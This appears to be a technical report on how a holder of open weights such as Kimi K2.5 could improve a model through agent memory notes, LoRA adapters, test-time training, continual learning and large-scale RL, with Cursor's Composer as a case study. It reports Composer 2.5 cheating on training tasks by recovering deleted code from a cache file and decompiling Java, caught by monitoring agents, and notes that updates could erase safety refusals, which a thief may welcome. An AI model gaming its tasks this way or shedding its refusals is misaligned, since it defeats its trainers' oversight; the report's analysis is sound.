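Notes about an agent's surroundings make it better informed, but enough notes about how to run experiments might make it a better researcher. For example, an agent that speeds up the software for running its own model might record that a certain server has faulty memory, which saves time only on that server. It might also record that kernels that look faster in an isolated test often lose the advantage inside a real program, and save a script that checks for this. With that script, the agent wastes fewer experiments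 on any kernel it writes later, including kernels for models that do not exist yet.

The published gains don't separate the two well. Asawa and colleagues built their tasks around hidden facts about one environment, such as a database's layout or an opponent's strategy, so that a strong model couldn't succeed on prior knowledge alone. A good score may therefore come entirely from learning those facts. The with-and-without comparison from *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* could separate the two if the agents worked on a new research problem in an unfamiliar codebase.

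### What a memory is worth to the holder

Memory kept outside the weights appeals to people with little training compute because writing a note takes a few hundred tokens, and any copy of the model can read it a second later. Turning experience into retrieved text with ALMA's designs cost about $0.09 in model calls across all four sets of tests, excluding the cost of finding the designs and running the agents.

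Sharing lessons among many copies requires an editor, either a person or an agent. If 10,000 agents each write one 200-token lesson a day, they produce 2 million tokens, too much for the 256,000-token window in the earlier example. Even with a bigger window, having every agent read all of it once would take 20 billion tokens, or about $2,800 at K2.5's rate. Having every agent read a 5,000-token digest instead would cost $7. The editor's choice of what to include in the digest matters more than almost anything an individual agent writes.

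A memory can also outlast the model that wrote it. Notes in plain English and programs in Python work with any model that can read them, so a holder who downloads a better open model can keep the findings from thousands of earlier runs. Some notes will need revising, particularly workarounds for the old model's weaknesses. Evidence for this kind of transfer is limited. Xiong and colleagues moved their memory designs from one OpenAI model to another and showed that the designs transfer, but they filled the memories afresh for each test, so they did not test whether the contents transfer too.

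A thief who copies only a model's weights does not get what the developer's agents have stored about its codebase, failed experiments and best procedures, because those notes sit in separate files. The stolen model would have to learn it all again. But the notes are easy to steal because they are small. Ten million tokens take up about 40 megabytes, while K2.5's weights take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. If a developer guards its weights closely but leaves its agents' notes on an ordinary file server, a thief could copy years of accumulated experience in seconds.

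## Small weight updates and training during use

Notes in an external memory help only when the scaffold finds them and the model rereads them. Fine-tuning stores the experience in the weights, so the model behaves differently even without notes. It adjusts the weights in the same way as pretraining but takes far less compute, mainly because it uses far less text. K2's pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning it on a firm's 100 million tokens of code would take about 1/155,000 of the compute.

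Memory is the bigger obstacle. For every weight it trains, the program must store a gradient, which is the change to that weight calculated from the latest examples. It usually also keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the huge amount of memory these averages take up as a key reason to look for methods that need less. If K2.5's weights and gradients take 16 bits each and the averages 32 bits each, the total is 12 terabytes, enough to fill 67 B200 chips, compared with four for running the model.

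### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone. The method, from *LoRA* (2021), adds a pair of small matrices beside an existing large one and trains only the small ones. If W is a weight matrix in the model, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, so it contains 64 million weights. B has 8,000 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 8,000 columns, where r is the rank. With a rank of 32, A and B together have 32 × (8,000 + 8,000) = 512,000 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many as W. A condenses the layer's 8,000 inputs into 32 numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the 8,000 outputs. An adapter can therefore make only a limited kind of change to each layer, but that is enough for most fine-tuning.

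Across a whole model the saving can be larger, because trainers often adapt only some of the matrices. *S-LoRA* (2023) gives an example in which the number of trainable weights falls 10,000-fold with comparable accuracy. The gradients and averages shrink by the same factor. If the original weights are compressed to 4 bits, holding them takes 500 gigabytes, which would be most of the memory needed to train K2.5. The amount of arithmetic falls much less, because the program still has to run every token forwards and backwards through the full network. It skips only the step that works out changes to the original weights, which is about a third of the total.

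After training, the holder can merge the adapter into the model by adding BA to W. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that the merged model is no slower than the original. The holder can instead keep the adapters separate and load whichever one a task needs. S-LoRA is a system for serving thousands of adapters from one base model, so one group of agents could use an adapter for writing kernels while another used one for checking proofs.

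### Training on one puzzle

Test-time training prepares a model for the single task it has to solve, whereas fine-tuning usually prepares it for a type of work. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried this on ARC, an older set of puzzles from the series that now includes ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

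A few pairs are very little to train on, so Akyürek and colleagues made more examples from them. They hid the answer to each pair in turn, for the model to predict from the other pairs. Reordering the pairs and rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids gave up to 250 examples per puzzle. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these, used it to answer the puzzle, and began the next puzzle with the original weights.

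The score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, rose from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent. Some of that gain came from a vote among answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle, which a frozen model can also do. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and reasoning tasks, gives a fairer measure because no voting was used. The model scored 50.5 per cent with ten examples in the prompt and 57.8 per cent after training on the same ten. The effect varied a lot by task, and accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent.

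Test-time training has not become the main way for language models to improve on puzzles, though *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that it would for tasks unlike their pretraining data. In their own comparison, Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length instead of using test-time training, at 82.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 with its weights frozen. Test-time training now looks more useful for hard open problems, where thousands of failed attempts can serve as training data.

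### Five hundred dollars per problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied RL to one problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a rank-32 adapter. In each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 attempts, a program scored them, and the training system updated the adapter. A full run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem on the fine-tuning service Tinker.

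Ordinary RL raises the average score, but someone looking for a record needs only one excellent answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one version of the model always scores 1, while another scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 2 the tenth time. The second has the lower average, 0.65. But with β = 5, J is 5 for the steady version and about 7.7 for the erratic one, so training favours the version that sometimes does something remarkable. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a high value early on makes training unstable and a low value later leaves too little signal to learn from.

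The system also starts new attempts from earlier solutions. It favours those that have led to the best results so far and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The table compares its results with those of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Best human result | Separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
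| TriMul, a kernel used in protein-structure prediction, on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39, a programming contest (points) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from measurements of gene activity in cells (score) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover also beat the best human score in a second AtCoder contest. But it only equalled the best known packings of circles in a square, narrowly missed the record on one mathematical inequality, and did no better than the top human entry on a kernel for running DeepSeek's models. On the gene-activity task, an evolutionary search using the same model with frozen weights scored 0.70, so training the weights added almost nothing there.

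Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested their method on the TriMul task with parts of it removed. The full method's best kernel took 1,203 microseconds. Reusing earlier solutions without training the weights gave 2,061. Training the weights but starting every attempt from scratch gave 5,274, hardly better than the 5,352 from doing neither. On this problem, reusing earlier solutions produced most of the speedup, and adding weight updates cut the time by a further 42 per cent. The comparison covers only one problem, with one run for each version, but it is cleaner than most because every version made the same number of attempts.

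The model does not carry what it learned to the next problem. The lasting product is the kernel or the proof, and the objective allows the trained model to do badly on average, so its adapter would be a poor starting point for other work. The method also needs a score that reflects partial progress. If a verifier can only pass or fail an answer and all 512 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

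This would still be practical with a much larger model. At the average lengths in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' work, a run involves about 490 million tokens, of which the model writes 410 million. With K2.5, this would take roughly 10^20 operations, a thirty-thousandth of the number used to pretrain K2. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, one server with eight B200s would need about a day and a half to generate the attempts.

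### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

Most self-improving systems change either the scaffold or the weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Hexo Labs, describes a system that can change both. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b attempts a task. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the complete log and either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of RL on a rank-32 adapter. If it starts RL, it also chooses the training method. In all three reported experiments, the second agent changed the scaffold first and turned to the weights when progress stalled.

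| Task | First scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench: choosing among 191 criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

LawBench consists of descriptions of Chinese criminal cases. The scaffold changes led the agent to build a conventional text classifier, which counts short sequences of characters and learns which sequences go with each charge. Tuning the classifier raised accuracy to 50 per cent, but then it stopped improving. The RL then trained gpt-oss-120b to write better classification programs, and accuracy rose by another 20 points.

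On the kernel task, scaffold changes gave the agent a timing tool and clearer error messages, but its kernels hardly got faster. After weight updates, it began to use techniques suited to the H100's memory. On the gene-activity task, scaffold changes only tuned the settings of a standard method called MAGIC. The first version with updated weights added two lines that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since a cell can't contain a negative number of molecules.

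The experiments don't establish Hebbar and colleagues' conclusion that scaffold changes improve how an agent searches, while weight updates give it knowledge of the field that no scaffold can. The rounding step is two lines of ordinary code that a programmer could have put into the scaffold, so the failure to find it may be due more to the search than to the limits of scaffolds.

The scaffold-only search for kernels seems to have been particularly weak. Its best kernel took 12,483 microseconds, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 5,390 from the same base model on the same task by sampling 25,600 separate attempts and keeping the fastest. SIA's weight updates therefore look much more powerful than they would if compared with a good search. The comparison also did not give both sides the same number of attempts or include a run with weight updates alone.

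A more serious problem with the LawBench result is that the model may have trained on the same cases that produced its final score. Hebbar and colleagues describe the 913 test cases as held out from the 5,332 training cases, but they also write that the RL scored each generated program on the test split. On a test of that size, picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 equally good programs could add about 6 points by luck alone. Training could add more, because it repeatedly pushes the model towards whatever worked on those 913 cases. Someone would need to test the system on a third set of cases to find out how much of the 20-point rise remains. The gene-activity experiment also used the same pancreas data for tuning and scoring, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned on that tissue and reported results on two other datasets.

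Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made all the decisions about what to change. SIA therefore shows a strong model improving a weaker one, not a model improving itself. A holder whose best model is the one being trained would have to use that model to decide its own changes, which SIA did not test.

Hebbar and colleagues also warn that the scaffold and the weights both adapt to the same fixed verifier and to each other's quirks, so the pair may do well on that verifier but fail after a small change to either the scaffold or the weights. Even so, both their results and TTT-Discover's suggest that training the weights can restart progress when a search over code has stalled. The TriMul comparison by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is the better guide to the size of the gain.

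### Keeping what the model learns

Test-time training discards the adapter, so it avoids the difficult problem of new updates damaging what earlier ones achieved. An agent that kept what it learned from every job would risk this damage with each of hundreds of updates to the same weights.

The best-known kind of damage is catastrophic forgetting, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks when a model trains on new data. It happens because the model uses the same weights for many skills. If the new examples are all about chemistry, a weight change that helps with chemistry can make the model worse at programming, and there are no programming examples to correct it.

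The traditional remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones, or to train the model to keep matching an older version's outputs. The holder of a stolen or downloaded model rarely has the original training data, but can use the original model to generate substitutes. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), research has been moving towards training a model on answers it writes itself during training. These answers are already close to what the model would normally produce, so training on them changes the weights less than training on text from elsewhere.

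*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with examples from an expert. Two copies of the model receive the same question, and one, the teacher, also sees the expert's answer. The other, the student, writes its own answer. At each token, the training program moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. Seeing an expert's answer made the model much more accurate on a test of choosing the right software tool. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them after seeing an expert's answer.

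Shenfeld and colleagues trained this model to choose tools, then to answer science questions, then to do medical reasoning. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. The method did not eliminate forgetting entirely, and it took 2.5 times as much arithmetic as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but better by 4 points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion.

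They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

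For facts like these, a note in the prompt works at least as well as any of the weight updates, provided the scaffold finds the right note, as it always did in this test. Weight updates are more useful for skills that are hard to write down, or when there are too many notes to search reliably.

A longer sequence of tasks gave much worse results with a closely related method. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, then science, tool use and programming, using a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's work. After the first stage, the model's mathematics score had risen from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent. By the end of the sequence it had fallen back to 34.4 per cent, and the tool-use score had dropped to 9.9 per cent, from 48.9 before any training. When the teacher's weights closely followed the student's, mistakes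 fed back into the training and performance collapsed to nearly zero after the third stage. A model trained with GRPO, a standard RL method that scores whole answers instead of correcting every token, reached only 44.7 per cent in mathematics after the first stage, but it finished the sequence better than it started in every category.

Wang and colleagues' results also show which skills are most at risk. After training in mathematics alone, the self-distilled model improved on closely related tests and on most very different tasks. The largest losses were on partly related tasks, such as a set of hard science questions where its score fell from 62.9 to 58.7 per cent. They attribute this to such tasks being close enough for the update to affect them but too different to benefit. This is a problem for an agent trying to improve at AI research, because its skills in programming, statistics and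 experimental design are partly related in the same way.

Akyürek and colleagues found similar interference on ARC puzzles, where one shared adapter trained on all the puzzles solved 24 per cent fewer than separate adapters did. A shared adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions made the tasks easy to tell apart and several tasks had a lot in common. Separate adapters are the safest choice for a holder, because removing one restores the original model exactly, but an agent using one adapter can't use a skill stored in another.

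### Losing the ability to learn

After a lot of training, a network can also become slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly it improved. The copies learned faster at first because practice with other languages helped, but at every model size, from 5 million to 314 million weights, later copies eventually began to learn more slowly.

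Larger models lasted longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline begins after

T = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights, leaving out the table that represents the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens.

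Applying it to K2.5 means extrapolating about a hundredfold if only the active weights count, which puts the limit at roughly 30 trillion tokens, or three thousandfold if all the weights count, which puts it at more than 500 trillion. Small updates would barely approach either limit. A holder who fine-tuned on 100 million tokens every day would need 27 years to reach one trillion. Forgetting is a much more immediate problem. If loss of plasticity did become a problem, possible remedies include stronger limits on the growth of the weights and resetting parts of the network that have become inactive, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test them and found no single cause that a remedy could target.

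### What laboratories have deployed

No frontier laboratory is publicly known to offer a model that keeps updating its weights from user interactions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights in large steps before release and then freeze them, so telling a chatbot it did well does not change them. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems work this way. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the stronger claim that no frontier model can learn through its weights while in use. Research systems with this ability exist, such as the service for deployed agents that *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Customers can also fine-tune their own copies of some models, and a company might be doing more internally than it has announced.

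Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the delay to trust problems as much as tooling problems. Before letting a model change its own weights, a company needs to know that users can't poison the training data, that private information won't leak into the weights, and that it can detect and reverse a bad update. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual updates could also gradually erase the refusals a model learned in safety training, because those refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities.

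Most of these concerns matter less for someone running a private copy. A laboratory serves millions of strangers from one model, but a private holder's agents can train an adapter overnight on their own work, test it in the morning on a fixed set of old tasks, and delete it if the scores have dropped. A thief may even welcome losing the model's refusals. Unlike written notes, however, each adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so someone who moved from K2.5 to K3 would have to retrain them all and would need to have kept the training examples.

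## Reinforcement learning on an existing base model

TTT-Discover spent about $500 on each problem and trained only a small adapter, whereas Cursor updated all trillion weights of Kimi K2.5 and, by its own account, used about three times as much compute as had gone into the base model. Training on Cursor's scale belongs to tier three and relies heavily on RL. How much a holder could gain from it depends on how soon the returns to RL compute flatten and whether RL can teach a model things its base could not do at all.

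### From attempts to a weight update

Most published systems use some version of GRPO, the RL method that scores whole answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a version that works like this:

1. **Sample.** The system picks a problem with a checkable answer and has the current model attempt it G times. Khatri and colleagues' usual batch has 48 problems with 16 attempts at each.
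2. **Score.** A verifier gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. **Compare.** The system works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others at the same problem. This number is the attempt's advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
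4. **Update.** The trainer adjusts the weights to make every token of an above-average attempt more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model then generates the next batch.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 15 are right, the one wrong attempt has an advantage of −3.9. Rare outcomes therefore have the most influence. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

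Developers vary the details. Cursor, for example, subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, because when every attempt is equally correct, the attempts differ only in small aspects of behaviour, and dividing would magnify those differences into a strong signal.

The update also treats every token of an attempt alike. This works well enough for a page of algebra, but a coding agent's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds of good ones hardly affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise signal. It inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's predictions. It then trains the model to make those predictions without the hint. This is a form of the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used to teach a model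 new skills.

### Why long tasks are expensive

In RL, each token of an attempt takes about eight operations per active weight, two to generate it and six to train on it. That is only a third more than in pretraining, but in basic RL the model gets one score for the whole attempt instead of a correct next token to learn from at every position.

Suppose K2.5 makes 16 attempts at a programming task and writes 200,000 tokens in each. That is 3.2 million tokens and about 8 × 10^17 operations for one problem. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, a B200 would need two hours just to write the attempts. For a mathematics problem with 12,000 tokens per attempt, it would need seven minutes.

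*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that harder tasks also need more attempts. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, 16 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, there is an 85 per cent chance that all 16 will fail, and it needs about 230 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A task that is both longer and harder therefore takes more compute per attempt and more attempts.

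Attempts finish at different times, so chips would stand idle if they all had to wait for the slowest attempt. Khatri and colleagues therefore divide the chips into generators, which write attempts, and trainers, which update the weights. The trainers send out new weights as soon as they are ready, and the generators switch to them in the middle of an attempt. Cursor did the same with Composer 2, using one cluster for training and several others in the United States and Europe for generation. Each update changed the model's trillion weights so little that the differences compressed to a few gigabytes, which the generating clusters fetched from ordinary cloud storage. Someone whose hardware is scattered could therefore use much of it for RL, though the trainers still need fast links to one another.

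Reinforcement learning requires spending on environments and tasks as well as chips. Each of Composer's attempts ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and one of Cursor's clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that reduced 450,000 code changes from public projects to 21,336 usable problems, because each problem needed tests that failed before the change and passed after it. Imitation websites where agents practise using a browser often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

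### From a small extra to most of the bill

RL began as a cheap addition to pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone on top of its V3 base, took 100,000 H800 chip-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this was 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek uses in its accounts, the run cost $200,000, compared with about $5.3 million for pretraining. Neither figure includes failed experiments or staff.

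Some developers then quickly increased the compute they used for RL. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Others moved more slowly. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using around 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had used a smaller proportion for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many organisations with a base model could therefore obtain enough compute to achieve the gains seen in early reasoning models. It is much less clear what they would gain from using ten or a hundred times more.

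### Curves with ceilings

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how scores rise with RL compute. They trained mostly on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 for testing, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

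In their comparison of methods at 16,000 chip-hours, the best method had a B of about 2, so a run makes a tenth of its total gain by a third of C_mid, nine-tenths by three times C_mid, and 99 per cent by ten times C_mid. Most of the improvement comes within a tenfold range of compute, and compute beyond that adds little unless something raises the ceiling.

Some changes to the training method raise the performance ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in one experiment, because small numerical differences between the generating and training software had been corrupting the updates. Longer reasoning during training and larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options in a recipe called ScaleRL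 and tested it on a model with 8 billion weights. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the score at 100,000.

The choice of base model mattered too. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. This favors people who already have a frontier model over those hoping to use RL to make up for a weak one.

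These ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. When Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. In total, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Training on new problems starts a new learning curve, so a plateau on the old ones does not prove that the base model cannot improve further.

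Forecasts are also less reliable outside the subject of the training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted an S-curve and a rising line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost identical up to step 200. After that, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run trained on both mathematics and code flattened like the S-curve. Mathematics scores followed the forecasts fairly well, but coding and planning scores strayed from them.

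### Ord's estimate and the reply

Toby Ord, who argued that most of RL's benefit comes from longer reasoning, has also estimated how performance scales with RL compute. Epoch AI explains that he used two charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Over the roughly hundredfold range each chart covers, more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, but more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL line is about half as steep, so climbing from 20 to 80 per cent through RL would take around 10,000 times as much compute. Ord found a similar pattern in later results for o3 and GPT-5.

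Ord extends this to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimates that such a step is worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore about a million times as much RL compute. RL's need for such large increases did not matter while it was a tiny share of the training cost. If RL costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

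Epoch AI agrees that running a model for longer is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks the model can already sometimes do, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes depend on only a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the cost, and methods have probably improved since. As evidence of this improvement, Epoch AI cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.

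The S-curve supports Epoch AI's caution about inferring a general law from one slope. With B at 2, going from a third to two-thirds of the total gain takes only twice as much compute, whereas near the ceiling a hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. Ord's line may describe only one method on one set of problems over one part of its curve. But ScaleRL's steep rise was measured with a small model on problems much like its training problems, so it does not show that RL scales well at the frontier. Anyone planning a large run would learn more from a short trial on their own model and tasks than from either estimate.

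### Composer, built on Moonshot's weights

Cursor is the best-documented case of a company putting this much training into another company's model. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor had used K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, through Fireworks AI's hosted service for RL and inference.

Cursor has published only percentages for the compute, but the estimate of 3 × 10^24 operations for K2's pretraining allows a rough conversion. Cursor attributes 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own work. Build Fast with AI, a training company's blog, splits the rest equally between K2 and K2.5, at 7.5 per cent each. If that split is right, the step from K2 to K2.5 took as much compute as K2 itself, and the whole base took about 6 × 10^24 operations.

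| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of the compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Operations in the base | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Operations in Cursor's training | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

Composer 2's total is about twice the minimum implied by K2's pretraining alone. The conversion assumes Cursor counted operations. If it counted chip-hours or dollars, its training involved fewer operations than the table shows, because generating attempts uses chips inefficiently.

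That inefficiency also makes the cost hard to estimate. If B200s performed all of Cursor's 1.8 × 10^25 operations at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, Composer 2 would have taken about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million at roughly $2 an hour. If all the work was RL, with attempts generated at the speed SemiAnalysis measured, it would have taken about eight times as many chip-hours and cost around $100 million. The true cost is probably between these, since Cursor also did continued pretraining, used faster low-precision arithmetic and had engineers who specialise in efficient kernels. Even at the lower estimate, training on 1,000 B200s would take almost nine months.

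### What Cursor got for the compute

Cursor compared Composer 2 with its base model on three tests. CursorBench consists of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers, Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Multilingual extends SWE-bench to several programming languages.

| Test | K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 in Cursor's scaffold |
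|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 76.8% |

The gain of 25 points on CursorBench brought an open model close to OpenAI's best at the time. But Composer 2, unlike K2.5, had trained in Cursor's scaffold on tasks chosen to resemble the work of Cursor's customers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scores hardly higher than K2.5 did in Moonshot's own setup. So a good part of the gain came from fitting the model closely to one kind of work. That may suit a holder who wants the model for one purpose, such as AI research, and can find enough tasks that resemble it.

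The continued pretraining before RL also seems to have mattered. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical RL. The copies that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same link in chess. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was a good guide to performance after RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster with each unit of RL compute. If this holds for large language models, a holder who cannot repeat pretraining will gain less from RL than a rival who can.

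Composer 2.5 used the same K2.5 checkpoint and almost twice as much of Cursor's own compute. Cursor reported in July 2026 that it scored 63.2 per cent on a newer version of CursorBench, at $0.55 a task. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 63.8 per cent at $7.59, and Fable 5 led with 72.9 per cent at $18.02. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. A model built on a base that Moonshot released in January could thus still compete with most frontier models at programming half a year later, though not with the newest.

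The extra training also produced more cheating. In tasks that required rebuilding a deleted feature, Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents, but a less careful trainer might have kept rewarding them.

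### Cursor's move to a new base

Cursor later moved on from K2.5. In June 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, described a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion weights, trained from scratch with SpaceX on more than 100,000 chips. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), reported that he expected to release it within weeks. On 8 July SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as trained alongside Cursor, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, calls it the first model the two companies trained together.

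Grok 4.5 is very probably the model Truell described, since the size and timing match. Cursor's share of the pretraining is less certain. Build Fast with AI's *Grok 4.5 Review* (2026) reports that the model is built on xAI's own V9 base and that Cursor's coding data was added during supplementary training. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and described Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. By November, the model list on Cursor's home page included Grok but no longer Composer.

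Cursor, the most successful builder on another firm's weights, chose to move to a new base model as soon as it could. It helped make that model, but only by joining a company with one of the largest collections of chips in the world. Without such a partner, a holder of K2.5's weights would have had to continue with K2.5 or wait for a better open release.

### Eighteen months on one OpenAI base

Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis describe a larger case. They say OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone, mainly through more RL. They explain that OpenAI had problems with pretraining during this period and has since fixed them.

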